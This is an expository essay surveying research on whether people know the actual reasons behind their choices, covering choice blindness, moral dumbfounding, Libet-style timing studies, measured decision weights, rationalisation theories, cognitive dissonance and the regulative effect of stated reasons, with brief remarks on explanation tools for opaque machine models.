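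On Carruthers's theory, the faculty receives only sensory information. This includes the sight of one's own behaviour, as well as feelings, mental images and inner speech, which an observer cannot share. A woman who hears herself think "I'll take the train" still has to interpret those words, much as a friend would if she said them aloud. She usually gets it right, because she has far more evidence than the friend does. She doesn't notice that she is interpreting, and Carruthers suggests this is because the faculty works on the assumption that minds know themselves directly.

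The theory accounts for both the successes and the failures that Nisbett and Wilson described. It predicts that people will do better than observers when they have plenty of private evidence, and will fall back on common sense when that evidence runs out. The theory is hard to test, though, because a rival theory that gives people direct access to their own minds can explain many of the same successes.

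In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) scanned people's brains while they explained choices they had not made, using the method of the choice blindness experiments. Explaining these choices involved a network of regions that people also use to understand others, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. It also involved areas linked to planning and to telling real events from imagined ones. Vogel concludes that people understand themselves with the same mechanisms they use to understand others. In a separate experiment, people missed swaps even after he had told them to look out for them, so politeness towards the experimenter cannot fully explain the effect.

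The scans fit Carruthers's theory but give it limited support. These regions are active in many tasks, including remembering one's own past and imagining the future, so activity there does not prove that someone is mind-reading. Confabulation is also a problematic test case, because even a believer in direct access would expect people to interpret themselves when they explain a swapped choice. Carruthers's theory requires that they do the same when they explain choices they really made. If a scan showed the network was more active during false explanations than true ones, that could even count against him, because it would suggest that true explanations draw on something else.

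### Moral judgement

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt applied the idea of invented reasons to morality. On his model, a person who hears about an act immediately feels that it is right or wrong, and that feeling produces the judgement. Reasoning comes afterwards, usually when somebody asks for it, and works like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge weighing the evidence. Haidt thought that reasons could still change other people's intuitions, and that people could, though rarely, reason their way to a verdict they did not start with.

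Jonathan Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory takes home a piece of a donated body that the laboratory was about to burn, then cooks and eats it. Only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and 13% accepted the cannibalism.

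The interviewer then argued against every reason the students gave. If a student mentioned the danger of inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Students often dropped a reason, looked for another and dropped that too, without changing their verdict. Some finally said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding".

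The interviews test whether a reason actually affected a student's judgement by removing it, much as one could test a hiring decision by changing the name on the file. If the danger of inbreeding had made the difference, a student who accepted that there was no such danger should have changed their mind. But the test only works if the student really accepts this and has no other reason for the judgement.

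Edward Royzman and colleagues made both objections in 2015. Many of their participants did not believe the story's claim that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. A reader can doubt that sex between siblings will leave their relationship undamaged, just as one can doubt a story in which a drunk driver is certain to get home safely. Other participants thought incest was wrong whether or not it hurt anyone, which is also a reason, even if it won't satisfy an interviewer who keeps asking about harm. After the researchers set aside everyone who held either view and questioned the rest about contradictions in their answers, hardly anyone still condemned the act without a reason.

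This reply seriously weakens the claim that people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason, but it doesn't show which reasons produced the judgement. A student may feel disgust first and then doubt that the act was harmless because it seems wrong, and that doubt would itself be a rationalisation. In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues found that people who endorse a principle when a researcher presents it often don't mention it when explaining their own judgement, and don't apply it consistently. To settle the question, researchers would have to change people's belief about the harm and see whether their judgement changed too. A story that merely asserts there was no harm doesn't do this.

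In an experiment published in 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt directly controlled a cause of people's moral judgements. They hypnotised participants to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, such as "often", and to forget the instruction. The participants then read about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Most saw nothing wrong with this, but some of those whose word appeared in the story condemned him. One explained that he seemed to be "up to something". The researchers knew that the disgust had swayed the judgement, and the stated reason was plainly invented.

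But few people reacted this way, and later research suggests that disgust from an unrelated source has little influence on moral judgement. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the available experiments in 2015, they found a very small average effect, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The story of Dan shows that people can invent moral reasons in the same way as they invent reasons for buying stockings, but it gives no evidence that they usually do.

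### The timing of decisions

Another argument, which goes back to experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, is based on timing. If the brain settles a decision before the person is aware of deciding, the reasons that come to mind when the person becomes aware of it come too late to have caused it.

In 1983 Libet and colleagues asked five people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see in a single trial, so the researchers averaged 40 trials at a time. When people had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported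 urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it.

The reported times are open to doubt. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep a fraction of a second after people pressed a button. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. A sound that follows a decision can't change when the decision happened, so the participants must have been partly inferring the time. This is a problem for Libet's measurement, but it fits well with the view that people work out facts about their own minds from the available clues.

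Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged the other half of the comparison in 2012. Libet had treated the start of the build-up as the start of a decision. They proposed that activity in the brain drifts up and down at random and that, when someone is waiting to move for no particular reason, the movement begins whenever this drift happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the level of activity x changes over each short interval Δt by

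(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down. The last term is noise, where ξ is a random number and c sets its strength.

Most of the time the activity stays below the threshold. But a researcher who lines up only the moments when it crossed, and averages the activity before them, will see a smooth rise, because crossings tend to happen when the noise has already pushed the activity up. In the same way, the average water level would rise in the days before a flood even if the rain fell at random. On this account, the brain commits only when the activity is near the threshold, much closer to the time when people report the urge, so the start of the readiness potential does not mark a decision.

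The model also predicts that people will respond faster to an interruption if their brain activity is already near the threshold by chance. Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people with clicks while they waited to move. The fastest responses followed a slow build-up that looked like a readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for a click that came at random.

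Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer lead in 2008. They scanned the brains of 14 people who chose freely between pressing a button with the left or right hand. Patterns of activity towards the front of the brain carried some information about which button a person would press up to seven seconds before the person was aware of choosing, and perhaps ten seconds allowing for the delay in the scanner's signal. But predictions from these patterns were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could do about as well using only a person's previous button presses. The early activity may reflect a slight leaning towards one side, which the person could still have overruled.

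Even if both experiments had found what their strongest supporters claim, we could learn little from them about why a manager turns down an applicant. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, and the instructions discouraged them from having one. The same goes for choosing between two equivalent buttons. Because participants had no reason for their choice of moment or button, nobody gave a false one. They did move for a reason, since they had agreed to take part, and they knew that reason before the experiment began.

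A considered choice also takes longer. A manager may spend an hour with a file before he is aware of reaching a decision, and his thoughts during that hour can influence it even if his brain reaches it half a second before he notices. The early brain activity might be how those thoughts have their effect. To tell whether the accent or the experience mattered, we would need to know what would have changed the outcome, and the timing of the last half second doesn't show that.

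Uri Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in 2019 by asking people to pick between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would receive a large donation, and in others both would receive the same amount either way. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered.

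## The case that people often know their reasons

Someone choosing between identical stockings, or deciding when to flex a wrist, has very few reasons to report. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have argued since the 1970s that people report their reasons more accurately when they have real considerations to weigh, and that participants in some of the famous experiments had no way of answering the questions they were asked. More recently, psychologists have measured how well people know what they weighed in a decision, and found that they know it better than most experts expected.

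### Early replies to Nisbett and Wilson

In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that no result could count against Nisbett and Wilson's thesis. Nisbett and Wilson could treat a wrong reason as evidence that people can't observe their own mental processes, and explain a right one as a common-sense theory that happened to be true. They had also never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't observe, so they could easily reclassify anything people reported correctly. The objection is only partly fair, because Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of outside observers, and the thesis would fail if people's own explanations were more accurate.

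Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that left participants unable to observe them. In an experiment, a detail counts as a cause if people who saw it responded differently, on average, from people who didn't. In Nisbett and Bellows's study of a job application, a woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee never saw the same file without the spill, so she could only imagine how she would otherwise have felt. Smith and Miller thought the study's statistical tests were inappropriate too, and they found clear evidence when they reanalysed it that readers had some access to what had influenced them. They advised psychologists to study under what conditions people have access to their mental processes instead of asking whether they do.

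Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they are attending to at the time. Someone doing a sum in their head can say "carry the two" because those words are already in mind. Someone describing a mental image has to put it into words first, but they are still reporting something they have in mind. But explaining one's motives often calls for information that the person never attended to, so they have to work out an answer, and the extra thinking may also change how they do the task.

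Delay makes reports worse. After a long series of problems, people remember little about how they solved any one of them, and with practice they stop attending to some steps. If an experimenter waits until the end to ask "How did you do these tasks?", people will piece together an answer from the little they remember and general knowledge.

On this account, Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave inaccurate reports because they had nothing to remember. A student who thought of Tide after memorising "ocean" and "moon" had probably never noticed the connection, and so had to guess when the researchers asked about it. Ericsson and Simon agree that the participants were guessing, but they think this tells us little about reports of things people did attend to.

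The case that people often know their reasons doesn't depend on taking their reports on trust. Detail in a report is good evidence only when the speaker would have trouble getting it from anywhere except memory. Suppose an experimenter asks someone whether they broke a problem into smaller steps. A plain "yes" is weak evidence, because they could say it without remembering the solution. If they name particular steps that suit the problem and match what they were seen to do, the answer is much harder to explain unless they remember. In the choice blindness experiments, detailed explanations were no more trustworthy than vague ones, but those participants could read the details off the photograph in their hand.

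A manager who thought aloud while reading an application might therefore give an accurate but incomplete report. When he noticed the two years, he would say that it wasn't much. He would not mention the applicant's accent if it had put him off without his attending to it.

### What the stocking shoppers knew

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four requirements for testing whether people are aware of an influence on their choice. Their answers shouldn't depend on factors that didn't affect the choice, such as a wish to look sensible. The question should cover only information relevant to the decision. The experimenter should ask it during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, and should give people the same cues they had when they chose. Newell and Shanks applied these requirements to several areas of decision research and found little convincing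 evidence of unconscious influences.

Newell and Shanks think shoppers in the stocking study were asked about the wrong thing, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually looked at the four pairs one at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the one before and switched to the new pair if it seemed no worse. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would always lead to the last one, on the far right. The shopper would have been judging quality throughout and would be right to say so. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

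This is a plausible account of what the shoppers did, but nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs this way. Even if they did compare them this way, position still made a difference, because fewer shoppers would have chosen the same stockings on the left. Position is therefore an actual reason by the definition used here, whether it worked directly or through a series of comparisons.

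The same problem comes up in hiring. An applicant's accent might make a manager read the rest of her file less generously, so that her two years' experience seems thin to him. He would be describing his thinking correctly if he said that her experience had seemed thin, but she would have got the job with a different accent. Newell and Shanks show that people may know the last step of a decision even when they don't know what led to it, but the applicant needs to know about both.

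*Telling Just What We Know* defends introspection on similar grounds. It argues that introspection can reveal only the decision process itself, but sceptics have tested whether people are aware of what caused that process. It also argues that sceptics have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper's wrong answer afterwards therefore doesn't show how well they could have observed the choice while making it. This may be right about introspection, but it gives little support for relying on reasons people give after the fact.

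Better evidence for the defenders comes from experiments in which people explain their own behaviour more accurately than observers do. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s. But much of this early work wrongly assumed that everyone decides by adding up all the pros and cons, weighted by importance. Many people take short cuts instead, so someone who described a short cut accurately could look mistaken.

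### Checking stated weights against choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for short cuts and ran the most thorough test so far. They analysed data from 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between pairs of options, which were either imaginary homes to rent or real films. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or a film's plot and dialogue. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering, and those who chose films later had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

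Afterwards the participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. They hadn't known these questions were coming, although the instructions had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had counted. Others have since tried this method on language models.

A made-up example with three attributes shows how this works. Ana compares homes by size, kitchen and quiet, each on a scale from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best. If she takes everything into account, the value of a home to her is

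V = (w₁ × size) + (w₂ × kitchen) + (w₃ × quiet)

where each w is the weight she gives to that attribute. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the model makes her likely, but not certain, to pick the home she values more. The probability that she picks home A over home B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where a higher β means that she is more consistent.

Ana says that her weights were 0.9 for size, 0.5 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet. In one pair, homes A and B are the same size, but A's kitchen is better by 0.6 and B is quieter by 0.6. By her stated weights, A is worth 0.24 more, and if β is 5 she should choose it 77% of the time. She chooses B, which could be a lapse, but she does the same with three more pairs like it. If her stated weights were right, the chance of her choosing B all four times would be only about 3 in 1,000. With weights of 0.1 for the kitchen and 0.6 for quiet,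 it would be 45%. A computer compares possible weights in this way across all her choices and finds the set that fits best.

| Attribute | Ana's stated weight | Weight fitted to her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The correlation between Ana's stated weights and the fitted weights is only 0.28, because she was right about size but wrong about which of the other two factors mattered more. Her stated weights are off by 0.33 on average. If the fitted weights had been 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the correlation would have been 0.97 and the average error 0.07.

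A fitted weight estimates how much Ana's choices would shift if a home had a better kitchen and nothing else changed. The comparison therefore tests whether she knows her actual reasons, not just whether her answer sounds sensible.

The researchers also fitted three shortcuts. People might decide on a single attribute, treat every attribute they cared about as equally important, or note which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighing in Ana's example. Only 40% of people used full weighing. To check the procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

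### How well people did

The average correlation between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But without people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. The results also held up when the researchers left out the attributes that people said they had ignored.

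Morris and colleagues had described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. On average, they guessed a correlation of 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty guessed 0.32 on average and were less accurate than the graduate students. Specialists had evidently become too sceptical about whether people know their reasons, at least for choices of this kind.

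People were less accurate when describing their method. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with about 17% for guessing, and here the experts' average prediction of 36% was accurate for homes. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People who thought they had more insight into themselves were no more likely to be right about what they had weighed, and none of the other traits the researchers measured explained the variation.

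The researchers paired each observer with one chooser. The observer saw all the same tables and choices, pressed the same buttons and earned a bonus for accurately describing the chooser's weights and method. The choosers earned nothing for accuracy. Even so, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. Choosers were also somewhat more likely to name the right method.

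These observers had far more to go on than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who never saw a file, but they still did worse than the choosers. Common sense can't explain the gap, and neither can the idea that people infer their reasons only from watching what they do, so the choosers must have known something the observers couldn't see.

The choosers may not have learned their reasons by introspection, though. A woman might know from experience that she hates small homes and infer that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and similar respects did no better either, but that is a weak check, since two people of the same age and background can want very different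 homes.

Carruthers could also accept the result, since a chooser who thinks "too noisy" while reading the table has private evidence to interpret. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that people know their reasons no better than a stranger does, but much weaker evidence about how they know them. For someone who only wants a correct answer, whether people know their reasons matters more than how they know them.

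A more serious limitation is that the table listed everything that could matter. The questions afterwards listed the same nine attributes, so nobody could overlook one or invent another. A manager would be in the same position only if his form had a line for the applicant's accent. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that are not spelled out, and that they may be reluctant to learn about their social biases or admit to them.

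### Choice blindness reconsidered

In choice blindness, people appear not to know which option they preferred a few seconds earlier, which seems worse than not knowing their reasons. Some philosophers think the preference itself has changed. In 2014 Dominic Lopes suggested that people who fail to notice the swap come to prefer the face in their hand because they believe they chose it. On this reading, a man who says he likes the dark-haired woman is telling the truth about what he prefers now, but doesn't realise that he preferred someone else a moment ago.

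People's later choices give this some support. When the Lund researchers asked participants to choose between the same faces again, participants tended to pick the one the experimenter had handed them. We also normally believe people who sincerely say what they like and act accordingly, even if they said something different before.

But the participants usually talk about the past. They say they *chose* the woman for her dark hair, which is false even if they like her hair now. So if this reading is correct, it supports the claim that people know their preferences, but not that they know their reasons. It also suggests that those preferences are easily changed, and it may not apply in all cases, since the Argentine study of political opinions found no lasting shift.

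Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In two computer experiments with 64 people in total, they measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more after a swapped picture than after one the person had chosen, even when the person didn't object.

What people said afterwards is stronger evidence. The researchers revealed that there had been swaps and asked participants to find them on a sheet showing all thirty pairs. With colour photographs, people identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass and wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other pairs. Of the ten people who had never objected to a swapped photograph, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. One had reacted to the first swaps with "Huh? I did not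 choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. People who do this are playing along rather than confabulating, because they know that what they are saying is false.

This explanation worked less well for faces, where people later identified less than a third of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor identified. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their being aware of it, and we can't tell which from pupil size. People can also mistake a wrong picture on a screen for a computer error, whereas a card trick gives them good reason to believe they are holding the photograph they chose. Vogel found that people missed swaps even when he had warned them. Silent detection has probably inflated the published rates of choice blindness, but it is unlikely to account for all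 of it.

People notice more when they know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Detection also rose, from 33% to 80%, in a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin's group (cited by Marchant and colleagues) when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had made their choice. So participants in the standard experiment may often have more access to their choice than they use.

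### Which choices people can explain

People explain their choices well when the relevant considerations are obvious, they pay attention to those considerations while choosing, and someone asks them soon afterwards. They explain them badly when the influence is something they wouldn't think of, such as a word pair they memorised earlier or the order of goods on a table. The two sides disagree mostly because they study different kinds of choice.

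Nisbett and Wilson could accept the high correlations that Morris and colleagues found, because they always expected people to be right about conspicuous and plausible causes, and the nine attributes were both. But their theory has trouble explaining why the observers did worse. If people rely on shared theories about what matters in a home, a paid observer who has watched all 100 choices should do at least as well as the person who made them.

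Morris and colleagues suggest two experiments that could show whether introspection explains the difference. In the first, researchers would use subtle visual cues to change how much weight people gave an attribute, in a way nobody would predict. If people could then report how their choices had changed, their common-sense theories would not explain their accuracy. In the second, researchers would guide people to attend to their own thinking as they chose. This should make their reports more accurate if they are introspecting, but there is no obvious reason it should improve their theories about themselves.

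Neither experiment would tell us whether people know about the influences they would rather not have. To find out, researchers could ask managers to judge a hundred recorded job applicants whose accents and experience varied independently, and then to say how much each factor had affected their decisions. Some managers might know that accent had swayed them and not admit it, so the researchers would have to promise anonymity and pay for accuracy. If the managers then gave accent its correct weight, their earlier silence would have been due to a lack of candour. If they still gave it no weight, while paid observers could see its effect in the same hundred decisions, the observers could tell an applicant more about why she was rejected than the manager could.

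## The case that invented reasons are useful

When a manager sincerely gives the wrong reason for turning down an applicant, he misinforms both her and himself. Several psychologists and philosophers nevertheless think that people invent reasons because it is useful. Some think it helps people learn from their own behaviour, others that it helps them persuade, and others that it makes them act more consistently afterwards. A machine would gain from inventing reasons only if it could get at least one of these benefits.

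### Learning from one's own behaviour

People have obvious reasons to tell others a flattering story about something they did. Cushman wants to explain why they also come to believe it. People who have just bet on a horse, for example, think it more likely to win than they did before. The bet doesn't change the horse's chances, so this looks like a plain error, and if the bet was a mistake, the new belief makes matters worse.

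Cushman argues that people do many things without reasoning about them. They recoil from heights by instinct, switch on lights by habit and follow their neighbours' customs. Natural selection has shaped the instincts, past rewards have shaped the habits, and harmful customs tend to die out, so all three carry information about what is dangerous or worthwhile. But people may never have put that information into words, and until they do, they can't use it when they plan. Cushman thinks rationalisation makes it available. After acting, a person works out which beliefs and desires would have led someone to do the same thing deliberately, and then adopts them.

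Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes jumps back from one. Beforehand, she would have put the chance that such an animal was dangerous at 20%. She assumes that someone who thought it dangerous would jump back 90% of the time, and that someone who thought it harmless would do so 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

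P(dangerous | jump) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So her own jump raises her estimate from 20% to 69%. The formula also keeps her from adopting silly explanations. As Cushman notes, she would have good reason to jump if snakes shot crossbows, but that was so unlikely to begin with that it remains unlikely after she jumps. He thinks people reach roughly the same result through simpler mental processes, without doing this calculation in their heads.

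Cushman calls the woman's explanation a "useful fiction". She jumped by instinct and had no belief about snakes at the time, so the explanation is false as an account of why she jumped. But many snakes are dangerous, and now that she believes this, she can do things her instinct would never have prompted, such as warning a child.

The manager could likewise reason that competent managers turn down weak applicants more often than strong ones, so the applicant he turned down was probably weak. Here the conclusion is worthless, because his reaction to her accent had nothing to do with how well she would do the job. Cushman claims only that rationalisation is useful on average. He also expects people to learn nothing from reactions they recognise as mistakes, such as jumping away from a rubber snake, but the manager doesn't recognise his reaction as a mistake.

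### Does it improve people's beliefs?

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, argue that people who rationalised in this way would count the same information repeatedly. Suppose a dog walker has an instinctive aversion to a riverside path, with a strength of, say, 1. He avoids the path one evening and concludes that it must be dangerous, which adds a belief of strength 1. The next evening, the instinct and the belief give him a total aversion of 2. If he explains that by strengthening the belief to 2, the total rises to 3 the evening after. He ends up terrified of the path, though he has learned nothing new about it since the first evening.

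A person could avoid this by remembering that his belief came from the aversion, but a rationaliser thinks the belief came first, so he sees nothing to correct. This is probably the most damaging objection to Cushman's theory, because it applies even when the original instinct was right.

Stanford and his co-authors also cite evidence that people adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral views. In their own experiments, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same.

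Other critics doubt that the effect is large enough to matter. Cushman relies partly on an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that people's ratings of the supposed choice rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale. They also dispute his example of pregnant women in Fiji who avoid certain toxic seafood. Cushman says the women avoid it simply because it is taboo, but most of them told interviewers that the food could harm their babies. These interviews don't settle the dispute, because the women may have inferred the danger from the taboo, as Cushman's theory predicts, or they may have learned about the danger first.

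Cushman accepts that the laboratory effects are small and argues that they should be, because the experimenters picked the holiday destinations at random and people had little to learn from their supposed choices. This defence is reasonable, but it means the standard experiments can't show whether rationalising improves anyone's beliefs.

Better evidence comes from research that Wim De Neys describes in another commentary. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents. Some immediately give the right answer, 5 cents, but struggle to say why it is right until they have had time to think. The justification they then find did not produce their answer, but it is sound, and they can presumably use it on similar problems.

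Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that most rationalisation is nothing like this. In their example, a newsstand cashier gives a customer, Dana, $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. She would condemn anyone else for doing the same. Dana finds her excuse before she acts, and might return the money if she couldn't find one.

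In his response to the commentaries, Cushman agreed that people often rationalise in this self-serving way, but distinguished it from the "self-benefitting" kind that his theory describes. He thinks both may rely on the same mental mechanism. It is still unknown how often people do the self-benefitting kind, a question he left to future experiments.

### Persuading other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People need to convince others who won't take their word, and to judge whether other people's arguments are any good. On this view, someone who looks for reasons only after making up their mind is using reasoning for its main purpose.

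The theory predicts that people will be easy on their own arguments and harder on other people's, so groups should often reason better than individuals because each member's weak arguments have to convince the others. Results from a well-known logic puzzle support this. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students this puzzle in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

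In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the Lund researchers tested the other prediction with a trick borrowed from choice blindness experiments. They had people write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't just being contrary.

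Groups do well on the card puzzle partly because anyone can check the right answer once somebody explains it. Discussion helps much less when everyone already agrees, because members then hear new arguments only for the side they favour, and their views tend to become more extreme. For example, if everyone on a hiring panel disliked an applicant's accent, they would soon agree that she had too little experience.

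Ellis and Schwitzgebel raise a further problem. Refuting a speaker's stated reason can change their mind if their belief rests on it, but a rationaliser will just look for another reason, as Haidt's students often did when they discussed Julie and Mark. Invented reasons can therefore help listeners decide what to believe, but they do much less to correct the person who offers them.

Altay and Mercier (2020) apply the theory to rationalisation, which they think mainly protects people's reputations. They point out that people rationalise less when they have acted in private, and that the reasons they give depend on what others will find acceptable. In one experiment, having to justify a decision made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with the values of each society. If people rationalised mainly to improve their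 own decisions, as Cushman thinks, it is hard to see why the audience would matter so much.

### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, is an older explanation of why people believe their own excuses. According to Festinger, people feel uncomfortable when they notice they have acted against their beliefs or desires. They can't undo the act, so they change the belief or desire. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns how harmful smoking is but, instead of quitting, finds fault with the evidence or thinks of a chain-smoking grandmother who has reached 90.

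In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to tell the lie. In his view, the students paid $1 lacked a good reason, so they reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

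In later versions, people usually write an essay against their own view. Some believe they are free to refuse, while others are told to write it. Psychologists call this the induced compliance method. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more, because the others can explain the essay by the instruction.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view shifted towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. But those who felt free to refuse did not shift significantly more than those who did not feel free. The shift may therefore have come from spending time on the opposing arguments rather than from justifying a free choice. In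 *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers (2024) adds that small samples and other weak methods are widespread in dissonance research.

### Being held to a stated reason

A reason that played no part in one decision can still affect the next. Some philosophers think that when people state a reason, they also commit themselves to acting in line with it, and call this the regulative effect. In 2022 the philosopher Uwe Peters used this effect to argue against the equal opacity argument, which defends opaque machines on the grounds that people are opaque too.

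Suppose the manager says he turned the applicant down because she had too little experience. On Peters's account, he is describing his decision but also making something like a promise. His colleagues will expect him to hold inexperience against the next applicant too, and will criticise him if he hires someone with even less experience. To avoid criticism, he checks his later decisions against the reason he gave. Experience then starts to influence him even if it didn't before, so his explanation becomes a better guide to what he will do.

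Peters argues that post hoc explanation tools lack this effect. For example, a model might use ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend, while a separate tool attributes its predictions to age. The tool does not change how the model works, so its explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who gave the same false explanation would be under pressure to make it true.

Peters argues that people generally live up to their stated reasons, since they seldom accuse one another of failing to. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people can complain only about inconsistencies they see. The manager's colleague, for example, may well not have known that he had hired someone with two years' experience a week earlier. The manager's commitment also does nothing for the applicant he has already turned down, and it could harm others if he starts rejecting good applicants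 with two years' experience just to be consistent.

### Keeping a choice one never made

Researchers can test whether people come to act in line with what they have said by looking at their later choices. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen demonstrated a flaw in many earlier experiments on how choosing changes preferences. In these experiments, people rate a set of pictures, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen picture's rating usually rises. But people may have liked that picture slightly better all along, and the first rating may have missed this. When Chen and Risen had people rate the pictures twice *before* choosing, the ratings of the pictures they later chose had already risen in the same way.

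The card trick used in choice blindness experiments avoids this problem, because people end up defending an option they had rejected. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces and then choose again from the same pairs. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when the experimenter had not swapped the photographs, 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. So after most unnoticed swaps, they preferred the face they had first rejected. When they rated each face on its own at the end, rejected faces averaged 5.2 out of 10 if they had been part of a swap and 4.6 if they hadn't.

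Political opinions can shift for longer. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) includes two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues. Some participants only confirmed their answers, while others also argued for them. A week later, both groups had moved towards the altered answers, but those who had given arguments had moved considerably further. This suggests that inventing reasons helped the new opinion last. The Argentine study, however, found no lasting shift.

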